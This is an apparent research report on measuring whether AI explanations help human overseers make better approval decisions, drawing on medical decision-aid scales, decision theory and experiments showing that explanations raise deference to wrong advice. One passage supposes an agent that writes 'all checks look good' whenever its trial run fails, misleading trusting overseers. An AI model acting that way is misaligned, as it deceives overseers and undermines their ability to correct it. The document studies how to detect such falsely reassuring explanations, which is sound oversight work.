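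The effective-decision items make sense only after the overseer has chosen. People rate whether they feel they made an informed choice that shows what is important to them, expect to stick with it, and are satisfied with it. A low rating for expecting to stick with the decision is not necessarily a fault, because an overseer may have a good reason to reverse an approval later, such as a failed backup test.

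Researchers have used the scale to study AI tools for patients. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis* describes a randomised trial of a decision aid that used AI to predict the benefits and risks of knee replacement for each patient. The trial measured decisional conflict and regret, but its primary measure was a decision-quality questionnaire.

A pilot trial shows why such additional measures matter. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, patients considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer averaged 33 for decisional conflict if they had used the chatbot and 53 if they had not. Chatbot users also reported less regret (17.5 compared with 37.1), but the two groups finished with almost the same average on a ten-point knowledge test, 4.0 and 3.9. The conflict scores alone would have made the chatbot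 look very successful, though the trial was too small to settle whether it teaches people anything.

A lower conflict score is more convincing when knowledge also improves. Both occurred in *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, a German study in which patients did significantly better on four of five factual questions after using the aid. The study had no control group, so the aid may not have caused all of the improvement.

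No published study appears to have given the scale to people who approve or reject an AI's proposals. Evaluations of AI explanations usually measure other things. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* names an experiment with 118 people as the most rigorous, and that experiment measured satisfaction, trust and self-efficacy. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected measures from healthcare studies, including decision time and how far people moved towards the AI's advice.

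The nearest precedent is an adapted 24-item version for doctors, used in *Decisional conflict of physicians during the decision-making process*. German and Belgian physicians chose among 12 treatment options for a simulated patient with advanced cancer and completed the scale at five points, including after reading the patient's chart and after watching a video interview. An evaluator could question overseers before and after they read the agent's explanation, to find out whether it raised or lowered their doubts. The evaluator would give the knowledge test only after the second set of questions, because taking it might make overseers notice what they don't know.

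## How much could an explanation improve a decision?

If overseers choose no better with an explanation than without one, the explanation may be poor, the overseers may have already known everything in it, or the best choice may have been the same whatever they learned. The measures from medicine don't distinguish between these possibilities. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose using decision theory to do so. They calculate how well an ideal decision maker would do with the same information, and use the result as an upper limit on what people could achieve.

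### What information is worth

The calculation starts from a decision task, which has four parts: the available actions, the possible states of the world, a utility function that scores every combination of action and state, and a probability distribution over the states (the prior). For the database migration, the actions are the two plans, and the states are whether each plan would lose a day's records. Take a hospital that considers a lost day 40 times as bad as two weeks of double work, and score the double work −1 and a lost day −40. With the prior risks of 2% and 0.1%, the expected scores are

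overnight: 0.02 × (−40) = −0.8

staged: −1 + 0.001 × (−40) = −1.04

so without further information the overnight plan is better.

Now suppose the AI agent has tried the migration on a copy of the database. Trial runs fail at 10% of hospitals. The overnight plan's risk of losing a day's records is 11% after a failure and 1% after a success, which still averages 2%. The staged plan's risk is 0.1% either way. If the trial run failed, the overnight plan scores −4.4, so the hospital should choose the staged plan, which scores −1.04. If it succeeded, the overnight plan scores −0.4 and remains the better choice. A decision maker who always learns the result and acts on it averages 0.1 × (−1.04) + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −0.464, compared with −0.8 for always choosing the overnight plan. Knowing the result is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.464 = 0.336, or nearly five days of double work.

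In general, for a signal *V* that takes the value *v* in a particular case,

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*) | *v*)]

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E(*u*(*a*, *s*))

value of information = *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

The ideal decision maker knows how often each signal accompanies each state, updates the prior accordingly, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody with the same information can do better on average. A signal has value only if it could change the choice. For example, a hospital that considers a lost day 500 times as bad should choose the staged plan after either result of the trial run, so even the clearest report of that result would have no value to it.

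### Three values of an explanation

Let *X* be the case details the AI used, *Z* the explanation, and *A* the decisions people make without it. *B* is the average score of real people who see the explanation, and *B*₀ is the average score of those who don't. Hullman and colleagues define three quantities.

| Quantity | Definition | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | Past cases with known states |
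| Human-complementary value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | The same, plus people's decisions without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | *B* − *B*₀ | An experiment that shows the explanation to some people and not others |

An evaluator can compute the first two values before anybody sees the explanation. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the details of the case. The explanation itself may provide part of that gain, *R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅), and people can get the rest only if the explanation helps them use the details better.

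The human-complementary value leaves out whatever people's decisions already reflect. *R*(*A*) is the score of an ideal decision maker who sees only those decisions, not the score of the people who made them, so people who were reliably wrong would be as informative as people who were reliably right. If people have information that the AI lacks, adding *A* to *X* raises the ceiling, and the evaluator should use that higher ceiling.

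ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, published a later version of *Explanations are a Means to an End* in 2026. The paper's summary for general readers restates the three quantities as questions about whether the task contains useful information that an explanation could reveal, whether people already use that information, and whether the explanation improves their decisions. In a blog post, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends running an experiment only if the first two quantities are high.

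### The biopsy example

Hullman and colleagues illustrate the method with doctors who see a chest X-ray and must decide whether to perform a biopsy. The score is 1 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for a biopsy on one who doesn't, and 0.5 for no biopsy. An ideal doctor therefore performs a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above 50%. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline *R*(∅), so perfect use of the X-rays would raise the average score from about 0.5 to about 0.62.

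Two of the four kinds of explanation tested were LIME and SHAP, common methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. The other two showed the most similar X-ray with the same prediction, or the most similar one with a different prediction. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but none of the explanations contained much of it. Nearly all the useful information that the baseline decisions had missed was in the X-ray itself, so an explanation could help only by directing doctors to it.

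However, no doctor made these decisions. The baseline came from rules applied to radiology reports, and the "disease" was heart dysfunction inferred from two blood tests. The utility function is also debatable, because it gives the same 0.5 for missing a disease as for sparing a healthy patient a biopsy. An earlier version of the paper used scores of 0, −100 and −10, under which a doctor should perform a biopsy only if the probability of disease is above 90%. The figure of 0.12 therefore depends on the scoring as well as on the X-rays.

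### What happened with real people

Hullman and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments in which people worked with an AI. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). These explanations contained 40–50% of the theoretic value and 26–39% of the human-complementary value, so people had something to learn from them.

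But highlighting random words also raised accuracy, by 7 points (3 to 10). Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had found in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the AI in this experiment consistently outperformed people, so anything that persuaded people to follow it more often would have improved their scores. The random highlighting may have worked as a placebic explanation. A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't by itself show that people learned from an explanation's content, and an evaluator should include a placebic version for comparison.

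In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The effects of the explanations ranged from −2 to +1 points. Almost none of the explanations held information that people's own decisions didn't already contain. Hullman and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result, but they made this prediction after the experiment, using its data.

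A better test is to design an explanation with the method and try it on people. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP to highlight information that people had not used in their own decisions. In an online experiment, people who saw this version alongside ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than those who saw only ordinary SHAP.

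### Why an ideal decision maker needs no explanation

Many explanations are computed only from the details of the case and the AI's prediction, which we can call *Y*. Hullman and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal decision maker who already has both:

*R*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Y*).

The left side can't be lower than the right, because the decision maker can ignore *Z*. It can't be higher either, because anyone who has *X* and *Y* could in principle compute *Z* and make the same decision they would have made after reading it. (The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell.) For the same reason, the prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal decision maker who has *X*.

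Real people may misread the details or combine them incorrectly. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a way out. Highlighting a path out adds no information to the maze, but following the path takes far less time than finding it. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people check the AI's answer.

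They also consider a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the closest one. They conjecture that showing a path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that showing the shortest paths to all three would. Similarly, in the migration, even an accurate explanation of the overnight plan alone doesn't let the overseer check whether that plan is better than the staged one.

Hullman and colleagues disagree that an explanation must help people check the answer. A general statement about the AI's accuracy can't verify a particular answer, but it can improve a decision by helping people see when to rely on their own knowledge. For example, an overseer who learns that the agent often misjudges old databases might remember that some of this hospital's records date from the 1980s.

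The proof also depends on assumptions that may not hold for overseers. An agent may read thousands of lines of logs that the overseer never opens. If those logs contain the trial run's result and the agent's recommendation doesn't reveal it, a sentence reporting the result is worth the full 0.336 to an ideal overseer. The sentence would be worth nothing if the overseer had already read the result in the logs.

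A language model may also draw on outside knowledge when it writes an explanation. This can help an ideal overseer only if the explanation reveals something about this case that *X* and *Y* don't. If the model looks up a fault that the tool's manufacturer reported this afternoon, even an ideal overseer could benefit. If it explains that old records often cause failures, an ideal overseer gains nothing, because by definition they already know how often failures occur, though this could be the most useful sentence in the explanation for a real overseer. Random variation in the model's wording doesn't affect the proof.

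The ideal decision maker is also impossible to fool, so a high value of *R*(*Z*) doesn't mean an explanation is honest. Suppose the agent writes "all checks look good" whenever the trial run fails, and describes the result in detail whenever it succeeds. An ideal overseer would know this pattern, treat the reassuring sentence as a warning, and gain the full 0.336. A trusting overseer would approve the overnight plan every time and gain nothing. Only an experiment with real overseers could show whether the explanations mislead them.

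### Judging reliance with hindsight

Researchers commonly say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they agree with it when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. They call accepting wrong advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Fok and Weld object that people can't know whether they are relying appropriately until they see the result. Suppose two loan applicants have identical details, and the AI predicts that both will repay. If one repays and the other defaults, the lender meets the definition only by having accepted the first prediction and rejected the second, although nobody could have told the applicants apart.

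The definition therefore has the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. A hospital that was right to approve the overnight plan would still count as overreliant if its records happened to disappear.

Some measures also record what people thought before they saw the AI's advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes one that counts how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice. This separates people whom the AI persuaded from those who would have agreed anyway, but it still depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. Judging advice by how it turned out is less of a problem when a careful person could have found the answer, as with a maze, than when the answer depends on chance.

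Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where it is expected to do better than they would. Guo and colleagues turned this idea into a measure in 2024. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person follows the AI. The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision maker choosing between the two answers. They divide the person's shortfall from this ideal into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

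For example, suppose an overseer and an agent disagree about 100 migrations, and the available information shows that the agent has the better plan in 60. An overseer who follows the agent in 60 cases chosen at random has exactly the appropriate reliance level, so all of this overseer's loss is discrimination loss. The overseer makes only about 52 good choices (36 by following the agent and 16 by overruling it), while always following the agent would have produced 60.

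Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions from a law school admission test, which Bansal and colleagues had also used. People followed the AI too often, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was why explanations had not helped. But following it too often reduced people's performance only slightly, far less than following it on the wrong questions did. An explanation that only made them more sceptical would therefore not have helped much, because they needed help recognising which answers were wrong.

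The measure assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's. But an overseer can also amend the plan, for example by approving the overnight migration on condition that someone tests the backup first.

### When the states or the values are uncertain

The evaluator can calculate these values only from cases in which the state is known. In the biopsy example, doctors would not learn whether a patient had the disease without a biopsy, which is partly why the researchers needed the blood tests. Similarly, a hospital that chooses the staged plan will never learn whether the overnight plan would have lost its records. If hospitals choose the staged plan mainly after failed trial runs, the overnight migrations that go ahead will make the tool look safer than it is.

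Another problem arises when every written explanation is worded differently. Each then appears only once in the data, with one outcome, so in a naive calculation the ideal decision maker could predict every outcome perfectly. Hullman and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar signals and checking the results on separate data. But this could group an explanation that states the 2% risk with one that omits it.

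The method also needs an agreed utility function, which preference-sensitive decisions may lack. Hullman and colleagues address this by considering many utility functions at once. When a choice between two actions depends on whether some event will happen, the better action changes at a threshold probability of that event. They represent each threshold with its own scoring rule, which is proper in the same sense as the Brier score. If one signal is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is provably at least as valuable for every decision that depends on that event.

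An evaluator can therefore sometimes rank two explanations without knowing what the hospital values. For example, an explanation that gives the exact risk is never worth less to an ideal overseer than one that only labels the same risk "high" or "low". But if each explanation is better at some thresholds, the ranking depends on those values.

One proposal for judging a single explanation is to use the lowest value across all thresholds. That value is always zero over the full range from 0 to 1, because no information could change the choice at the extremes, so the evaluator has to restrict the range. The table shows what the trial run's result is worth to hospitals with different values, on a scale where 1 equals two weeks of double work.

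| How many times as bad a lost day is as the double work | Value of knowing the trial run's result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 |
| 40 | 0.336 |
| 53 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0 |

The result is worth most when the ratio is 53, where the two plans are about equally good without it. If the nurses, the patients and the IT department agree only that the ratio is between 20 and 80, the result is worth at least 0.12 to each of them, and the agent's explanation should include it.

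This is only a partial answer, because someone must still choose the range, and the utility function may leave out something important. A commenter on Hullman's blog post imagined an AI that advises a student not to study physics because she will probably regret it. The AI explains that the physics department mistreats women, and the student enrols out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation made her decision worse, but she may have learned about something that matters more to her than regret. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover such cases. If overseers score worse after reading an explanation, the evaluator should ask them why before concluding that it misled them.

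## Do AI explanations lead people to better decisions?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation has made little difference to how well people decide. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found no significant gain from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues with a similar result. They also cite an experiment that three of them published in 2021, in which people who read explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's predictions.

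That last comparison is the relevant one for overseers. People are often much more accurate when they see an AI's answer than when they work alone, but an overseer always sees the AI's proposal, so the comparison needs to show what the reasons add to it.

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others. Newer experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice, and their findings suggest the second.

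### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, with and without help from an AI that was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence. Three of the four groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the AI, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

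The table shows how much each kind of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Wrong advice did significantly more damage when it came with a written explanation than when the AI gave only its answer, so the explanations do not seem to have helped people judge the AI's answers. The overall gains, in the last column, did not differ significantly between the four kinds of help.

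Those overall gains also depend on how often the AI was right. If people reacted the same way however often it erred, the written explanation would beat the bare answer whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Its lead is 2.9 points at the experiment's 83% and would be 4.2 points at 95%, although readers would accept each wrong answer just as readily. When the AI is good, explanations that persuade people to accept its answers can therefore raise average accuracy, even if they never help anyone spot an error.

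The written explanations rarely invented features of the skin. More often they cited signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves differed in shape. A lay reader could look at the photograph and agree, without knowing that some harmless moles look like that too.

Lay people were also poor judges of an explanation's quality. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the AI was right, written explanations raised accuracy more than heat maps or similar photographs did, and this advantage was more noticeable among explanations the dermatologists had rated poorly. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

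### Experts and beginners

Xu and colleagues gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name up to three possible diagnoses for photographs covering 34 skin conditions. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the journal version reports a gain of 25.8 points with the AI's answer alone and 17.7 with the written explanation, which is not a significant difference.

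When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, regardless of what help they had. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know. For a less experienced reader, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

Part of this apparent resilience may come from the difficulty of the task. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy and had many correct answers to lose, while the physicians had few. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's different wrong diagnosis would lose no accuracy. A better test would be how often the physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

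The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so both groups faced the same difficulty. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This supports the idea that experience protects people, but the measure is crude. Each participant saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, so someone who ignored the AI and got those wrong on their own would also count as deferential.

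Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence became a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. When lay people received wrong advice, however, the explanations made their confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Confidence that tracks accuracy could help an overseer even if the explanation did not improve their answers.

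Lay people who deferred to the AI had been less accurate before seeing its advice than those who did not (65.8% compared with 72.5%). The people with most to gain from a good AI therefore also seem least able to notice when it is wrong, which weakens the hope that explanations will make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge.

### Following the AI more without deciding better

Marusich and colleagues tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The others also read an explanation by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

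Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The persuasive explanation had a similar effect that was not quite significant. The extremely persuasive explanation had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

The researchers looked at right and wrong predictions separately to find out why following the AI more had not made people more accurate. People who saw only the prediction followed the AI more often when it was right, so they had some sense of which predictions to doubt. Explanations weakened this tendency, and much of the extra following occurred when the AI was wrong. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The finding makes sense, though, because the model wrote its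 explanations from the same table that participants could see. By the reasoning in the previous section, such explanations could not help an ideal decision maker, and could help real people only by making the table easier to use.

Fewer people beat the AI's accuracy after reading explanations in the two persuasive styles (18 and 19 out of 80) than after reading neutral ones (25) or seeing only the prediction (24), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

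*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries in a competition on health equity, for a total of 3,002 screener-entry pairs, according to an abstract from UMass Amherst. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendations, and others also read its reasons.

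Lane and colleagues, in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that screeners did better with AI recommendations than without them, whether or not the AI gave reasons. The reasons made screeners follow the AI more often but did not lead to better decisions than the recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a newer version of the paper, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In that version, the reasons made screeners especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, and some of the rejected entries were ones an independent expert panel wanted to advance.

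The two versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons are better than no AI, but in both the reasons added nothing useful. MIT Solve reports that AI assistance brought novices closer to experienced reviewers, which fits the results for skin photographs. Novices can gain a lot by following an AI that is usually right, whether or not they understand why.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for the psychological reasons behind such results. Two hundred people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw which features had influenced its answer. The researchers counted how often people abandoned their own correct judgment for wrong advice. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and this perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer such mistakes. It was also indirectly associated with more of them, through greater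 trust in the AI's competence and a tendency to hold the AI responsible for the decision.

The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign trust or feelings of responsibility, so they cannot be sure that these caused the mistakes. If explanations do shift responsibility to the AI, that is a particular problem for oversight, because a hospital appoints an overseer so that a person is responsible for the decision.

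### Favourable results and the format of explanations

Other researchers have reported benefits. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured an effect on clinicians' decisions, 23 of them positive. But these counts don't show how large the effects were, and a study that measured decisions did not necessarily check what happened when the AI was wrong. Only six studies in the review examined safety. Two were positive, two were negative, one was mixed, and one found no effect.

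Clinicians' trust and confidence are easier to improve. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, both rose when dermatologists saw explanations. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM4Trust* that step-by-step reasoning makes users more willing to accept a language model's ratings of who can be trusted in a network. Many researchers do not ask users anything. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

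The strongest recent evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no reasoning, a differential diagnosis that listed five possibilities in order of likelihood with a short reason for each, or a chain-of-thought explanation that argued step by step for a single diagnosis.

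| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Share who followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% (first of the five) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the step-by-step explanation were 7.2 points more accurate (0.3 to 14.2) than those who got the standard answer, but they did not rate this format as much more helpful than the others.

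Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 made fewer mistakes when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. They note that this check removes the cases in which the AI's support made the most difference. It is still the most direct comparison of formats, so it is unclear how much the reasoning itself helped.

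Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with the step-by-step explanation and the standard answer, though Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues believe that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. It may do so in comparison with the differential diagnosis. The step-by-step and standard formats differed most clearly when a correct diagnosis came with a flawed explanation. In those cases, 94.0% of radiologists followed the diagnosis in the step-by-step format and 81.2% in the standard one. With a sound step-by-step explanation, 90.8% followed the correct diagnosis. The radiologists seem to have paid more attention to whether the conclusion was plausible than to whether the reasons were right. But these comparisons are between different cases, and GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

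The result for the differential diagnosis is more surprising, because one would expect a list of alternatives to make people think harder. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down the list. The researchers suggest that five named possibilities look like a complete set, so readers stop considering anything else. The list was also ranked. An agent could likewise give the overseer a ranked list of five ways to migrate the database tonight, and the overseer might never think of the staged plan.

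### Does it help to decide first?

In the skin experiments, half the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, a possible remedy if an explanation can pull people towards a wrong answer. The other half saw the advice at the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, either for lay people or for physicians.

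Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that seeing the advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. It also made people more deferential. The largest change was among physicians who read written explanations, where the deferential share rose by 19 points. This suggests that expertise may not protect people who have not yet formed a view, but the evidence is thin. The 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, with about 19 in each, so the 19 points represent only three or four people. Among lay people, the average rise of 8.4 points was not significant.

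There is also evidence against making people decide first. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. People who have already decided may ignore good advice as well as bad. If so, the better order depends on how often the AI is right and how much worse it is to accept bad advice than to reject good advice.

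People may also dislike the extra work. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that several ways of withholding or delaying advice reduce overreliance but make the experience significantly less pleasant, and some take more time. It instead proposes predicting what the person would choose and explaining why the AI's choice is better. If the overseer had the staged migration in mind, such an explanation would compare it with the overnight plan, although the AI would still be arguing for its own plan.

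A hospital that already records overseers' values before showing them the explanation could ask them at the same time which plan they prefer. The explanation would then have to address that plan. Zewe reports a similar suggestion for medicine, where the user gives a diagnosis before the AI points out other conditions to consider.

### Claims that a reader can check

These results probably differ partly because readers could check some explanations but not others, although none of the experiments above tested this directly. Lay people in the skin study could see that a mole was lopsided, but not judge how much that should count. Participants predicting incomes could find every fact from the explanation in the table and still not know how well those facts predict income. In both cases, the explanations may have seemed more trustworthy than they were because people could easily check the facts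 but not how well they supported the conclusion.

A physician can check more of that step because they know which signs matter. But the radiologists who accepted correct diagnoses with flawed reasons show that people who can check don't always do so. They had little reason to check if the diagnosis already looked right.

Some experimental evidence supports Hullman and colleagues' point that information can help people who cannot verify an answer. Marusich and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain the AI was than when they saw only its prediction. For the overnight migration, this suggests opening the explanation with the 2% risk and the doubt about very old records.

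The task probably matters too. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival. Most people know little about mushrooms, so a lack of expertise does not rule out a benefit.

Experiments with human readers are still needed to find out which explanations have this effect. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also found that well-written explanations are not always useful, but its readers were language models.

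### Decisions without a right answer

Almost all these experiments used tasks with a correct answer, such as deciding whether a mole is melanoma or whether a student passes. This lets researchers count mistakes, but they learn little about how explanations affect tradeoffs like the one between the two migration plans.

Accuracy can even hide a tradeoff within such a task. With AI help, lay people's accuracy rose by about 6 points overall and 11 points on harmless moles. Since half the photographs showed melanoma, accuracy on melanomas can only have risen by about one point, so the AI mostly reduced false alarms. Someone who considers a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor would have gained much less than the overall figure suggests.

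People can also know the right answer without knowing what to do about it. Lutton (2026) reports on a trial in *JAMA Dermatology* in which people who saw an AI's predictions correctly identified skin conditions from photographs 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who used an ordinary web search. The people who saw the predictions were also more confident, but they did not understand the next steps for care any better. The trial tested predictions rather than explanations, but an overseer could similarly learn, correctly, that the migration will probably succeed and still not know what to do if it fails.

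Screening competition entries comes closest to an overseer's problem, because nobody can look up which projects deserve to advance. Lane and colleagues used an expert panel's judgment as the standard, which is reasonable but builds in the panel's view of how much risk an unusual idea is worth. A funder that wants a few great successes should accept many failures, while one with a small budget may prefer safe projects, so the two would disagree about which rejections were mistakes. If GPT-4's reasons made screeners more cautious about unconventional projects, they changed how screeners weighed risk against promise, and we can't tell whether that was an improvement by counting correct decisions.

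## How can an evaluation detect an explanation that raises approval but lowers understanding?

An explanation can raise approval by helping overseers recognise good proposals, or by leading them to drop justified doubts about bad ones. An evaluator can distinguish these effects only by showing overseers both kinds of proposal and checking what they know after reading. We call an explanation falsely reassuring if it raises approval but lowers understanding or the detection of flaws. The experiment described below would combine the measures from earlier sections to look for such explanations. No published study appears to have used all of these measures together, but researchers have tried most of them separately.

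### Auditing the text

Before recruiting participants, an evaluator can check the explanation for omissions, which overseers are unlikely to notice themselves. In *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) explain that people tend to ignore missing information, which can lead them to overvalue or undervalue a treatment. They define balance as complete and unbiased presentation of the options and the information about them, in both content and format.

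Asking readers whether a text is balanced is a poor way to find out. In the ten studies that Abhyankar and colleagues compared, between 16% and 96% of respondents found the decision aid completely balanced. Aids that set out the options side by side got the best ratings, at least 70%. But a side-by-side layout can look balanced whatever it contains. An agent could describe the overnight and staged migrations in two columns and leave out the 2% risk.

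The auditor therefore needs a list of options and harms that doesn't come from the explanation. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew decision trees for 20 decision aids from an approved list and found that 12 did not discuss every branch. Some grouped several alternatives as "do not take". A tree for the migration would include postponing it and running it overnight after someone has tested the backup, as well as the two plans the overseer has been considering. In *‘What happens if I do nothing?’*, two people independently checked whether each decision aid included the option of no active treatment and gave figures for its consequences. The researchers then discussed whether any omission was reasonable.

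To score explanations, the auditor could adapt the instrument in Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2009), *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies*. Two raters independently score each of 47 items from 1 to 4. Thirty decision aids received overall scores between 33 and 82 out of 100, and the raters agreed fairly well (an intraclass correlation of 0.80). The most useful items for AI explanations cover whether the text gives the positive and negative features of each option, compares them fairly and states how often each outcome occurs in a defined group. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* lists two more criteria, that probabilities for different options should cover the same period and use the same denominator. An explanation that gives the probabilities as "two in a hundred tonight, or one in a thousand over two weeks" meets neither criterion.

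The agent's original explanation would do badly in this audit, but that alone wouldn't prove it harmful, because overseers might already know the missing facts.

### Four groups and two kinds of proposal

Overseers first record their values, or the evaluator gives them the hospital's written mandate. The evaluator then assigns them at random to one of four groups:

- no explanation, only the proposal
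- the agent's explanation
- a placebic text of similar length and tone, such as "this plan best meets the requirements of the migration"
- a balanced brief that has passed the audit

Everyone can open the same records, including the log of past failures.

Many researchers use only the first two groups. Shymanski and colleagues consider this a mistake, because they expect almost any explanation that isn't obviously false to satisfy people more than none. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, they also describe an earlier study in which placebic explanations changed people's trust in a system that recommends healthy choices as much as real ones did. If the agent's explanation has the same effects as the placebic text, its content has probably made little difference. Unlike the bare proposal, the balanced brief shows how well overseers could have understood the decision.

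Each overseer judges some proposals that the evaluator knows are sound and some that the evaluator knows are flawed. The flaws must be ones that nobody could reasonably accept, or that clearly breach the mandate, so that overseers aren't marked down for having different values. It would help to write the proposals in pairs that differ in a single fact, such as whether anyone has tested the backup, and to show each overseer only one of the pair. Close choices should go in a separate set, where the evaluator can check whether an explanation makes the choice seem clearer than it is, without counting either answer as wrong.

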